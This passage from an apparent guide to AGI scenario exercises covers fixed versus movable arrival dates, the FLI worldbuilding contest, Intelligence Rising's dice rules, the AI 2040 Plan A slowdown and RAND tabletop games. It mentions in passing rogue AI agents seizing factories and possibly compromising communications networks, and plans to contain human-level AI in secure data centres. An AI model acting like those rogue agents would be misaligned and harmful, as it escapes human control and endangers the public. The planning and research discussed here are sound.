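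The choice between insertion and inference depends mostly on how the organisers will use the result. If they want to know how today's institutions would cope with a sudden shock, they can test that directly with insertion. If they plan to give advice of the form "when AGI arrives by 2028, do this", inference is better, because anyone who follows that advice will live in one of the worlds that produced AGI by 2028. A single scenario can't represent a 46% chance of a dominant developer, so the organisers would need one version with a dominant developer and one without, and in this example should give them nearly equal time.

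### A contest that fixed the date and the world

In its 2022 worldbuilding contest, the Future of Life Institute fixed far more than a date. Every team had to accept seven ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is improving fast, and AI is remaking one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China maintain a steady but uneasy balance of power.
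- India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
- The world has avoided major wars and other worldwide disasters.
- Life in 2045 is no dystopia, and people can expect a bright future.

The contest's geopolitical rules keep the world close to that of 2022 for 23 years, at least five of them with AGI, while RAND does something similar over 12 to 18 months. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), the two organisers explained that they wanted a year that most people alive could expect to see, and that they kept the rest of the world familiar so that teams would concentrate on AI. Aguirre admitted to some tension between the power of AGI and a world so little changed. He made it part of the entrants' job to resolve this by explaining how people had kept control of AGI and why it had not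 made the world unrecognisable.

The contest therefore used both methods. The organisers inserted AGI into a familiar world, and the teams had to infer a history that could lead to that world. On the entry form, teams had to give at least two events and one statistic for each year from 2022 to 2045. Teams that covered fewer than ten years faced disqualification.

Critics of the announcement doubted that any plausible history could lead to the world it described. They objected because of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Someone who expects a fast takeoff, lasting months or a couple of years, expects superintelligence well before AGI has existed for five years, and doesn't expect the present balance of power to survive it. On this view, the rules implicitly exclude every fast takeoff. One critic said they described a world with no takeoff at all,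 since even a slow one would upset relations between states.

A defender of the rules replied that, under one influential definition of a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles in two years.

1. Doubling in eight years means average growth of about 9% a year.
2. If growth reaches 9% halfway through that period, four years of it remain.
3. The two-year doubling comes next, so at least six years pass before growth becomes faster still.

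If "AGI" means the AI that exists when growth reaches 9%, it can be more than five years old before the world becomes unrecognisable. The critic replied that those six years would still bring serious upheaval between governments. The critic seems to have the stronger case on the balance of power, though the defender did show that the first three rules can be true together. The defence also only works with a modest definition of AGI. Yelizarova had defined it on the podcast as AI at least as good as a human at every task, and such a system might quickly push growth well past 9%.

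One of the people responsible for the rules pointed out that a fast takeoff isn't guaranteed, and cited a Metaculus forecast that gave about 20% to a takeoff longer than 60 months. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls the rules impossible, but it also means that, on the organisers' chosen forecast, the rules covered only roughly one in five AGI futures, even before their conditions on war and the balance of power. A reader who took the contest as an answer to "what if AGI arrives by 2040?" would also have accepted its assumptions about all three.

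The main defence was that the organisers wanted a positive vision, not necessarily a likely one. They argued that people who can picture a good outcome may be able to make it more likely, and that otherwise people would have only catastrophes to think about. Another critic accepted this aim but warned that hopeful stories could mislead. Someone who asked for hopeful stories about COVID-19 in January 2020 would have received stories in which the virus spread less easily and masks worked better than they really do. A government that planned from those stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too mild to stop the virus.

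Assuming a happy ending has the same effect as assuming the date did in the 46% calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer gives a 20% chance that controlling AGI turns out to be easy, and that a bright 2045 has an 80% chance if control is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Given a bright 2045, the chance that control was easy rises to 50%. Half the hopeful stories then depend on the luck of control being easy, though the writer has learned nothing about AI. The critic proposed asking teams to be realistic about conditions that nobody controls and to let the good outcome come from what people do. One of the people behind the rules agreed that such stories are more useful.

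Michael Vassar, whose team took third place with a world called "Hall of Mirrors", said in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), a podcast about the winning entries, that his best guess was that AGI would progress much more slowly than in his story. He thought it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop even that fast and for people to handle it carefully enough to survive. His team's solution was to lock the AGI away. The only AGI in their 2045 is Siren, which DeepMind quarantines so strictly that even people who hear its music are screened and monitored. Narrow AI systems, which are good at particular tasks, do nearly everything else.

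This satisfies the rule that AGI has existed for five years, but it removes AGI from the story, so an analyst who read "Hall of Mirrors" for lessons about living with AGI would learn mostly about narrow AI. In the same interview, Vassar called the world close to a best case, put the chance of its falling apart before 2045 at more than 70%, and said he had tried to avoid assumptions with less than about a 10% chance of being true. That filter is sensible for single assumptions, but a scenario that combines several of them can still be very unlikely. Three independent assumptions with a 30% chance each have less than a 3% chance of all being true.

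Other teams went in very different directions under the same rules. Future of Life Institute interviewers described the world of the winning entry, "To Light", as deeply transformed, with an AI-designed pill that greatly extends life and eradicates most diseases. "Core Central", by seven academics, has one centralised AGI system. Jackson Wagner was a finalist with a future in which governments use prediction markets to make wiser decisions. Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* recommends another entry, in which a superintelligent AI designs a fungus that lives inside people and makes them healthier and cleverer. The organisers wanted this variety, so for them it was a success. In an exercise meant to compare policies, the same variety would make it impossible to tell whether an inspection agency did better in one group because of its design or because that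 group's AGI was in quarantine.

### Facts to fix

The finance ministry exercise from the end of the previous section already has an assumed date, 1 December 2028, and an event, the full automation of AI research and development. Before anyone writes a briefing, the organisers need the other facts. These entries are invented too:

| Fact to fix | Entry for the finance ministry |
|---|---|
| What arrives | AI that does all AI research and development without human staff; most other office work still needs people |
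| Who has it | Two American companies, with a Chinese company about nine months behind |
| How they built it | Larger versions of present methods, in very large data centres |
| Warning signs | By early 2028, AI did half of both companies' research, and both said so publicly |
| Whether people control it | It behaves well in tests, but outside experts disagree about what the tests prove |
| Who knows | The companies and three governments; the public learns of it in the second briefing |
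| What else has changed | Dearer electricity, heavy borrowing by data-centre firms, less hiring of graduates |
| What happens next | No further jump in ability during the four weeks that the story covers |
| What stays the same | Budget law, ministers and alliances, as on the day of play |

Several entries follow from others. If the companies relied on enormous data centres, for example, somebody had to pay for them and power them, so the economy of 2028 must differ from that of 2026. Some facts may be hidden from players, as RAND hid the culprit until the second turn, but the organisers still have to know them. Otherwise two facilitators may answer the same question differently.

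### Signs of an inconsistent scenario

Inconsistencies usually come from a fact that the plot needed and nobody followed up. Some are easy to spot:

- The AI is brilliant in one place and absent everywhere else. If rogue agents can take over factories around the world, other people probably have AI of similar ability that could help to stop them.
- Nobody reacted on the way. Companies automated half of their research over two years, and no parliament, union or rival army did anything.
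- The background makes the date less likely. AGI arrives early in a world with a chip embargo, strict licensing and falling investment, and the briefing has no explanation.
- The definition slips. The rules describe a system that can do any task, while the story contains a clever assistant.
- Everything went right at once, and the briefing gives nobody credit for it.

An easy test is to remove every date from the draft and ask two or three outsiders what year it describes. If they guess next year for a story set in 2040, the background is too much like the present. Another is to ask someone to explain in a few sentences how the world got from the day of play to the assumed arrival. If that person has to invent an election, a breakthrough or a treaty, the designer should either add it to the briefing or change the date.

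### When an unchanged world is good enough

An exercise can reasonably assume that the world will look as it does today when AGI arrives if its lead time is short, its story ends soon after AGI appears, and its question is about institutions that exist now. Robot Insurgency meets all three conditions well. Its second turn comes only a week after its first, and RAND wants to know which capabilities and plans officials would lack in such a crisis. Whether the power grid could survive the attack depends very little on which company was ahead in the AI race.

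Adding AGI to an otherwise unchanged world does harm when the resulting advice depends on a fact that would be different if AGI arrived on the assumed date. Participants in Robot Insurgency noted that AI talent is currently concentrated in the private sector, so a government team able to analyse a rogue model might need partnerships with AI companies. That is reasonable if dangerous AI arrives and nothing else has changed. It would be much less reasonable if the government had reached AGI so quickly by hiring those people into its own programme, but a scenario that only adds AGI gives players no reason to consider that.

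Organisers should avoid the shortcut when AGI arrives many years from now or has already existed for years when the story opens. It is also a poor choice for an exercise about who wins a race, since the state of the race may have affected when AGI arrived.

Where they do use it, they can limit the damage by writing the exceptions into the instruction. For the finance ministry it might read: "Budget law, ministers and alliances are as they were on 1 December 2026. Electricity prices, company borrowing and graduate hiring have changed as your briefing describes. If your decision depends on anything else, ask the facilitator before you assume it is the same."

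## Deciding whether players can change the date

The finance ministry in the running example has almost no influence over when AGI arrives, because it controls a budget but not chips or research. If the organisers gave the same briefing to the US National Security Council, someone would soon propose slowing the American companies down or sabotaging the Chinese one. The organisers need to decide beforehand whether the date is fixed, so that nothing the players do can change it, or movable, so that their decisions can bring it forward or push it back.

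### What a fixed date rules out

With a movable date, the arrival date is no longer a separate input. It depends on the other three:

date = g(policy, actors, rest of the world)

If players can change the arrival date, a policy can affect the outcome both directly and by changing when AGI arrives. Fixing the date removes the second effect. This hardly matters for an emergency fund, which doesn't change the pace of research. But people propose a pause, export controls on chips or a national crash programme mainly to change the date. A fixed-date exercise therefore includes all the drawbacks of these policies but leaves out their main benefit.

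Suppose a group orders chip controls in a game that fixes AGI's arrival at 1 December 2028. Allies complain and exporters lose money, but AGI still arrives that day. Players will see the controls fail, or avoid them if they know the date is fixed. Neither result is evidence about chip controls, though someone writing up the game could easily report that "participants saw little value in restricting chips".

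Facilitators also have to keep the story believable. If players bomb the leading company's data centres and AGI still arrives on schedule, the facilitators have to give a reason, perhaps that a rival was only a few weeks behind. That explanation changes who has AGI, which the organisers had decided before play began.

A fixed date does little harm when players have no way to change it. In early free-form sessions of Intelligence Rising, the designers tried adding teams that neither did advanced AI research nor governed it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that these teams had few useful actions and rarely affected how the game went. A fixed date also suits stories that open after dangerous AI exists, as in Robot Insurgency. It also suits discussion games in which players' decisions have no consequences.

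The instruction that states a fixed date should also state that players can't change it. For the finance ministry, one sentence is enough: "AGI arrives on 1 December 2028 whatever you decide, and the date already allows for anyone's attempts to slow down or speed up AGI development."

### A date that depends on research and dice

The game Intelligence Rising has a movable AGI date. In its first versions, the facilitator decided how fast AI advanced. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes games of four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and reached 2035 with reports that AGI existed. These early games usually ran until radically transformative AI appeared, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential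 Risk in Cambridge. Players could affect when it appeared, but only through the facilitator's judgment of what was plausible.

The designers later replaced part of that judgement with rules. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players, and the account by Gruetzemacher and colleagues together give this sequence for a round:

1. Four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies, negotiate with one another. A two-year round takes about half an hour to play.
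2. Each team chooses two policy actions, such as passing a law, hacking a rival or recruiting researchers. At least one must be public.
3. Each team assigns all of its AI "talent", a score that stands for researchers, data and chips together. Talent can go to basic research or to products and capabilities, and a team may keep its research secret.
4. The facilitator resolves the moves with six-sided dice, counting a 5 or 6 as a success. In the 2019 rules, a research project got one die for each unit of talent.
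5. Successful basic research unlocks the next level of the technology tree.

The tree has two lanes of four levels each, one for language and models of the world and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Research at the fourth level leads either to AGI, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals, or to Comprehensive AI Services, a broad collection of AI tools that together could transform society just as much. Everyone loses if a team deploys either without enough safety work, or if a score for global stability falls to zero, so some games end without either arriving safely.

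Teams can bring the date forward by recruiting talent, stealing research or neglecting safety, and push it back by attacking a rival's laboratories. They can also agree to slow down together. The facilitator may then ask each party in secret whether it is complying, and the more effort the teams have put into verification, the harder it is to cheat. Even if everyone keeps the agreement, progress may continue, because the facilitator can introduce a breakthrough as somebody else's discovery.

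The effect of the dice on the date is easier to see in a simplified version where a team works through the four levels one at a time, rolls the same number of dice every round, and needs one success to finish each level.

| Dice per round | Chance of finishing a level in a round | Average time for four levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 24 years |
| 2 | 56% | 14.4 years |
| 3 | 70% | 11.4 years |
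| 6 | 91% | 8.8 years |

Halving a team's dice from six to three delays AGI by less than three years, but cutting them from three to one delays it by more than 12. A team with even one die will eventually reach AGI. No team can reach AGI in under eight years, however many dice it has, because each level takes at least one round and players can't change the length of a round.

### Blockades that slow AI without stopping it

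In the games Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, teams repeatedly cut off the supply of chips, which usually slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the teams trust each other less. In a typical case, China blockades Taiwan's chip exports, American companies fall behind, and the US response lowers global stability even if the two sides avoid a war. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for chips was China's main reason for moving against Taiwan and led it to seize the factories of TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer. The seizures set Western companies back a long way and sometimes helped China, when it could restart production.

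The finding is plausible, because a company that can't buy new chips still has its old ones, its staff and its methods. But it also follows almost directly from the rules, since talent is a single score that combines researchers, data and chips, and a blockade removes only part of it. The facilitators decided how much to remove, so the games can't show how many months of delay a real blockade would cause. They may have made the blockade too mild, because they assumed that TSMC's new factories in Arizona would be producing chips in 2026 or 2027, and now expect 2028. The designers added separate rules for chips because a participant complained that chips deserved them.

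The games are better evidence about whether people will try to change the date, and what happens between them when they do, than about how long a pause would delay AGI. Pauses often led to better endings, for example, but defections were common in the few games with an agreement to slow down. These observations of players' behaviour don't depend on knowing the exact length of the delay.

### Comparing runs that end at different times

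A movable date makes it much harder to say why one run went better than another. Suppose one group sets up an inspection agency that takes 24 months to open, and another team in the same game happens to blockade Taiwan. The blockade delays AGI, so the agency is ready in time. A second group sets up the same agency, but nobody blockades Taiwan and AGI arrives before the agency opens. The agency was equally good in both games, and the results differed only because the first group had more lead time.

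Luck adds to the problem. In the simplified game above, a team with three dice needs 11.4 years on average, with a standard deviation of about three years from the dice alone. If a chip policy reduced that team to two dice, the average delay would also be about three years. Organisers would need roughly 14 games with the policy and 14 without it before the difference reached twice its standard error. A standard session of Intelligence Rising takes about four hours, so detecting a three-year delay that the designers wrote into the rules would take more than 100 hours of play.

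Organisers can reduce this noise by rolling the dice once, before the first run, and using the same list of results for every group. Runs won't be perfectly comparable, because groups that make different choices will use the numbers for different things. But a shared list prevents one group from getting AGI four years earlier than another just because the facilitator rolled well.

Long rounds also make short delays hard to represent. A policy that delays AGI by six months may matter a great deal to an agency that needs 24 months, but in a game with two-year rounds the facilitator has to either take away a die, which may overstate the effect, or ignore the delay.

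### AI 2040 and how its delay works

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence by ten years. The team explains in its launch post that superintelligence would otherwise have come in 2030. The team calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

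Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Combined with a few details from other accounts, it goes like this:

1. In the late 2020s, a run of alarming AI developments convinces the US government that it has no control while the race with China continues. The president proposes a joint regime. China accepts, partly because it is losing and would benefit from an enforced tie.
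2. Both countries declare where their computing hardware is, and the world stops all new training runs while they negotiate, as the Substack writer hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary*.
3. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where each side can send auditors to check the other.
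4. Training resumes under a ceiling on what AI may be able to do, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies must publish their research methods, and a consortium decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use.
5. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. Very large numbers of AI systems at that level then work on how to prevent misalignment, inside data centres designed to contain them.
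6. Around 2040, once people are confident that these systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. The AI systems then develop superintelligence.

The ceiling causes the delay. Tracking chips only makes cheating visible, and total computing power keeps growing. The ceiling depends on governments being able to hold back better algorithms, which are much easier to hide than data centres. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's launch post, one critic guessed that regulators couldn't slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He imagined an American agency of 200 people trying to determine whether an Indian company had left something important out of a paper, while also handling complaints about bias and about a floating data centre that harmed fish. Another commenter reported that one of the scenario's authors had conceded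 on a podcast that regulation would have to account for most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress, because publishing the algorithms wouldn't be enough.

Alexander argues against waiting much longer than a decade because the risks of waiting grow with time. The agreement might collapse, as arms-control treaties have. A country could use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed to build a dangerous AI in secret, which the team estimates would take somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let almost anyone train such a system. People would also stay exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics for longer while they wait for AI's help.

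These reasons limit the delay but don't set it at ten years. Alexander admits that superintelligence comes soon after the 2040 handover "just for narrative flow", and says people should wait until 2100 if the aligned systems say they need that long. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's position, write that the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. The policies in the story therefore only partly determine the year in the title.

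The scenario also can't show whether the United States would choose these policies. According to Alexander, the writers stipulated that America makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests and cheat when they have reason to. The scenario supports the claim that a delay of about ten years might hold if American leaders did all of this. In a game, the American players might refuse to take the first step.

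Anyone turning the scenario into a game would also have to decide who raises the ceiling, when, and what happens if the two countries disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly criticizes the plan for giving plenty of detail about making computing power visible and destroying it, but no real procedures for making decisions.

### What happens if the delay fails

The most important objection to the plan is that a long delay makes failure more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the argument concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and progress speeds itself up. The agreement holds software back from about 2030 but lets hardware accumulate. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes such an explosion about five times faster, so the speed-up after several tenfold increases is:

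speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases in computing power)

Forethought applies this rule to the growth in the scenario. If the explosion would have taken a year in 2030, the agreement's collapse in later years would look like this:

| Agreement collapses at the start of | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 × | 1 × | One year |
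| 2033 | About 100 × | 25 × | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 × | About 600 × | Less than a day |

The 2040 figure depends on how fast hardware grows after 2033. The scenario's own range gives a speed-up of about 240 to 1,600 times, which would still compress a year into a day and a half or less. The rule itself is more doubtful. It may hold for one tenfold increase but fail over four in a row, because some experiments take time however much hardware is available. Even if the true speed-up were a tenth of Forethought's, governments in 2040 would have about six days to respond.

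Banned algorithms accumulate too. Since companies must publish their methods, a government or company that broke the agreement could start using every banned technique at once. Forethought adds that a growing number of countries and companies would be able to do this during the 2030s. Each might be tempted to cheat first for fear that another would.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Someone who thinks an ordinary race is 99% likely to end in human extinction has little to lose from making it faster. The plan looks much worse to someone who puts extinction at 10% and expects a shortage of computing power to prevent an intelligence explosion, because the plan removes that shortage.

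The AI Futures Project knew about the problem before publication, as Forethought acknowledges. The scenario's solution is mutually assured compute destruction, where "compute" means computing power. The United States builds nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips work only while China keeps sending encrypted permission. China's data centres are in Canada under the same conditions. If either country cheats, the other can destroy its hardware. In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo also concedes that the extra hardware would make a renewed race go faster, and says that data centres built after the deal should be destroyed if it breaks down. He speaks of one or two tenfold increases, which matches Forethought's figure for 2033 but not the four tenfold increases it calculates for 2040.

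Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors might need days to detect cheating, by which time the explosion could be over. Forethought doubts even more that a government would carry out the threat. Under Plan A, the victim of cheating has to strike first, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the victim of an attack retaliating. To stop a quick recovery, the country that strikes would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because both countries keep some older chips in reserve, and if only those were left, China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth.

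Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add hardware later if they needed it, whereas few would agree to destroy hardware they already had. In the launch discussion, one person suggested dismantling the chip industry altogether, and thought it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But 100,000 hidden chips could give a country a large advantage in a world with hardly any data centres, though they would give it little in a world full of them.

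More hardware makes the collapse of an agreement faster, while less hardware makes a secret project more powerful. Neither side claims to know which danger is greater. Forethought leans towards starting with software but is sympathetic to the plan as a whole. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* ranks collapse as a greater risk than secret projects and recommends preparing for it before allowing hardware to grow.

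Because of this dispute, organisers who let players move the date need to record at least two things. If they measure a slowdown only by the months it adds, Plan A scores ten years and the results leave out its main danger. They could also record, at the end of every turn, how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take if all restraint ended that day.

### A baseline with rules for moving it

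Organisers can compromise between a fixed date and a fully movable one by choosing a baseline date and publishing rules for how each action changes it. The simplest rules give each action a set effect. For example, chip controls might add five months and a national crash programme might remove six. This is easy to use, but an action changes the date by the same amount whether players take it on the first day or a week before AGI arrives.

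A better rule changes the pace of research from the day the action takes effect. The baseline in the running example has 21 months of research left when the story opens on 1 March 2027. Suppose chip controls have no effect for six months and then remove a third of the computing power. Research then runs at about 75% of its normal speed, by the AI Futures Project's conversion rate. That rate was meant for an intelligence explosion, so using it for ordinary research is a guess, but players can see where the number came from.

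1. During the first six months, research continues normally, which leaves 15 months of work.
2. At 75% speed, 15 months of work takes 15 / 0.75 = 20 months.
3. AGI arrives after 26 months, on 1 May 2029, which is five months late.

A crash programme, again with invented numbers, might take three months to organise and then raise the pace to 150%.

| What the players order | Arrival | Change from the baseline |
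|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 December 2028 | |
| Chip controls on the first day | 1 May 2029 | 5 months later |
| Chip controls after a year | 1 January 2029 | 1 month later |
| Crash programme on the first day | 1 June 2028 | 6 months earlier |
| Both on the first day | 1 September 2028 | 3 months earlier |

In the last case, the price list would have moved the arrival date only one month earlier (6 − 5 = 1). The pace rule moves it three months earlier, because the crash programme starts working sooner and finishes much of the research before the controls take effect. A facilitator can do this arithmetic in a spreadsheet during a break.

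The rules need to cover a few more points before the first run:

- **Limits.** Set an earliest and a latest date so that the session can finish. If players push AGI past the latest date, record "later than", without inventing a year.
- **Reversals.** State what happens when a government lifts a restriction. A ban on training that leaves research and chip-making alone may lead to a sudden catch-up.
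- **Other actors.** Decide how much a policy does if only one country adopts it.
- **Visibility.** Tell players which effects they would know about. An official would know that the controls exist, but probably not that they bought exactly five months.

Even when players can change the AGI arrival date, the designers still assume how many months each action moves it. Suppose a group chooses chip controls over its allies' objections, and the rules then delay AGI by five months. The choice is evidence about the group, but the five-month delay comes from the rules and should never be reported as a finding of the exercise.

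An easier compromise is to fix the date during play and reopen it at the end. In the final 20 minutes, each player privately writes down how many months each proposed policy would have gained or lost, and why. RAND's "The Day Before" step is a natural place for this. The answers are only opinions, but so are the numbers in a rule sheet that the organisers fill in themselves, and the players may know more than the organisers about chip factories.

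### Choosing by research question

| Research question | Suitable date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could an existing institution cope if AGI arrived on a given day? | Fixed | All groups face the same deadline |
| What should people with no influence over AI research prepare? | Fixed | They couldn't move the date in reality either |
| Will rivals race, cheat or cooperate when timing is at stake? | Movable, with simple rules | Players' behaviour is the result, so rough effects will do |
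| How much time would chip controls or a crash programme buy? | Movable in a written or computer model | The answer depends on the size of the effects, which players can't supply by playing |
| What would a successful slowdown have to include? | A target date, as in *AI 2040* | Writers can work out which steps the target requires |

Organisers who start with the fourth question often want a game because officials will attend one. They would do better to settle the numbers with specialists first, then use a game to find out whether anybody would adopt the policy and stick to it.

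If an organisation wants to know both whether governments could slow AGI and whether its own agencies would be ready, it can run two exercises in order. In the first, players can change the date, and each group ends with its own arrival date. The organisers then pick an early date and a late one from these and use each as a fixed date for the agencies in the second exercise. The agencies can't dispute the deadline, and the organisers can point to the decisions in the first exercise that led to it.

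## Running the exercise and comparing actors, institutions and policies

Once the arrival date is fixed, organisers can change something else and see whether the players' advice changes with it. In the running example, AGI arrives on 1 December 2028 in every run. The organisers could change the actor by replacing the finance ministry with the central bank. They could change an institution by requiring a vote in parliament before ministers can spend emergency money. Or they could change a policy by telling half the groups that last year's budget set up an emergency fund and the other half that no fund exists.

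Published AGI exercises rarely do any of this. Organisers usually run the same scenario with successive groups and note what recurs. They learn how much advice varies between groups, but not whether a different institution or policy would have helped.

### RAND's two-hour meeting

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting of the US National Security Council. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players speak for their department's interests but don't have to imitate whoever holds the post. Smith and colleagues describe this sequence:

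1. An expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions.
2. The facilitator leads a discussion of the government's aims, the courses of action that staff have suggested, and what might follow from each.
3. A second briefing moves the story on, usually for the worse, and the group discusses it again.
4. The facilitator asks the players to judge their first response in hindsight.
5. Some groups finish with "The Day Before".

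A notetaker records the discussion. Analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes and pick out the judgements the advice depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wanted ready in advance.

RAND kept the format short so that it could repeat the exercise with many kinds of people. Girven says the first 52 sessions took more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to 13 or 14 people per session.

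This format suits collecting ideas better than comparing groups. Each answer the expert gives tells one group something about the scenario that other groups may not know. If a group asks whether hospitals still have power and is told they do, it plans for a milder crisis than a group that never asked. Organisers can prevent this by using the same written answer sheet in every run. The notetakers also record needs that players only imply, so some of the "capabilities" in the results are the analysts' inferences. Comparisons need to use what players wrote down or voted for.

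For the finance ministry, an invented two-hour plan could look like this:

| Minutes | What happens | What the organisers keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Rules, including the sentence that fixes the date | |
| 10–25 | First briefing; the expert answers from the sheet | Any question the sheet didn't cover, with the answer |
| 25–30 | Each player privately writes down a sum for the emergency fund and a reason | The slips |
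| 30–60 | Discussion and a joint recommendation | The sum, and who disagreed |
| 60–70 | Second briefing, in which the public learns about the AI | |
| 70–95 | Discussion and a revised recommendation | The new sum |
| 95–100 | Each player privately writes a second sum | The slips |
| 100–120 | Back to December 2026: what should the ministry have started then? | A list, with a named office for each item |

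The private slips record each player's reaction to the briefing before the discussion, so 12 slips give 12 separate reactions. If a persuasive deputy minister then wins over the whole room, as may happen, the 12 players' views after the discussion are closer to a single observation.

### What kept coming up

For Robot Insurgency, which had 50 players across its four runs, Smith and colleagues usually state how many groups raised a point. This is good practice and allows a rough tally:

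| Raised by | Point |
|---|---|
| All four groups | Who was behind the attack, and whether more attacks would follow |
| All four groups | Whether the government could shut down chosen machines without shutting down everything |
| All four groups | How to strike back at the rogue agents, and how to work with China against them |
| Two groups | How the public would react, and what to tell people |
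| Two groups | Security and civil-rights worries about building shutdown switches into products |
| One group | The agents had probably compromised the world's communications networks |

Only one group raised the possibility that the agents might control the networks, but this may be the most important point. In every run, players recommended responses that needed large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. If the agents controlled the networks, those plans would have failed as soon as anyone tried to communicate. The number of groups that raise a point measures how readily it comes to mind, which is a poor guide to its importance.

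The script partly explains the high counts. In the story, the US government is already struggling to identify the attacker and considering a shutdown of digital systems, so all four groups would probably have discussed both regardless of what their members believed. The format also affects the low counts. The civil-rights worries came up in "The Day Before", while groups were working out how to introduce the switches, and not every group plays that step.

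Predd and colleagues report that players in Two Moonshots debated what was holding American companies back. Players often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and also suggested giving AI developers access to sensitive or even classified data. Access to data might help within the Chinese programme's 12 months, but looser energy rules probably wouldn't, because power stations and transmission lines usually take longer than that to build.

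In Viral Uplift, Shenk and colleagues found that players' advice depended on whether they thought AI had merely strengthened biological threats or had changed them completely, and on whether they would restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them. Players gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This looks like one of the safer recommendations in the series, because it would help against a natural pandemic even if nobody ever built AGI.

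Players in all three exercises wanted better information, faster. They wanted someone to check a company's claim to have AGI in Two Moonshots, identify an attacker in Robot Insurgency, and spot an outbreak in Viral Uplift. RAND could reasonably conclude that the US government lacks technical analysts, but the exercise format may also explain these requests. RAND's research questions include what information players sought, and officials who get a confusing briefing and two hours to respond will nearly always ask for more information, so an exercise about a bank failure might produce similar requests.

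### Groups, countries and crises

The RAND series so far allows comparisons between groups and, more loosely, between crises. Crises are hard to compare because the AI, the enemy and the players all change at once. The synthesis across scenarios that Girven promised could show which needs recur, but not why advice differs between crises.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), from RAND's European branch, describes the same crisis exercise played in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which allows a comparison between countries. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who exploit FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing. With only one session per country, a difference between the French and German results could reflect who happened to attend rather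 than a national view. A second group in each country would let the organisers check whether two French groups differ as much as a French and a German one.

Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, ask what businesses and civil society could do where governments are too slow. They draw on five tabletop exercises, interviews and a literature review. Combining these sources is a sensible way to build a list of options, but it makes it hard to attribute any particular option to the exercises.

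None of these exercises varies a policy, and the reason is partly their purpose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a classification by Bartels, from 2020, of four kinds of game that can inform policy:

| Type | What organisers do | Example for the finance ministry |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Draw out experts' ideas of how a problem works and might develop | Which parts of the budget would AGI hit first? |
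| Alternative conditions | Change the circumstances and compare the decisions | Do ministers set aside less if parliament has to approve spending? |
| Innovation | Look for options that break with current practice | Is there a better tool than a fund? |
| Evaluation | Judge players' actions against a standard | Did the group release money within the legal deadline? |

RAND's reports are mainly system exploration, with some innovation in the wish lists. Smith and colleagues plan to move towards alternative conditions. In later runs they may let players trace a cyberattack quickly, or set the same crisis in a country that has already invested in protecting its infrastructure, which would allow them to compare policies. If players still couldn't agree on a response after learning who attacked them, RAND would have a reason to doubt its finding that attribution is the main obstacle.

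### Assigning the policy

Organisers have to assign the policy themselves, as Smith and colleagues plan to, because players who choose a policy may differ from players who don't. If groups that set up an inspection agency usually reach a safer ending, the agency may have helped, or cautious groups may be more likely to set one up and also take fewer risks in everything else. If organisers instead choose at random which groups get a briefing that says an agency exists, caution should be about equally common in groups with and without one.

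For the finance ministry, the versions could be:

| Version | Who decides | Emergency spending | Fund in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Finance ministry | Ministers can act at once | No |
| A | Central bank | Ministers can act at once | No |
| B | Finance ministry | Parliament must vote first | No |
| C | Finance ministry | Ministers can act at once | Yes |

Each version differs from the base in only one column. If version C added a parliamentary vote as well as the fund, nobody could tell which had changed the advice.

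Players have to learn the changed fact early and in the same words each time, and nothing else in the briefing should hint at it. The scenario also has to stay the same once the comparison begins. Smith and colleagues refined theirs as they went, which is fine for pilots, but a designer who wants a comparison should run one or two pilots first, make corrections, and leave those pilots out of the results.

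### Nobody waited in Intelligence Rising

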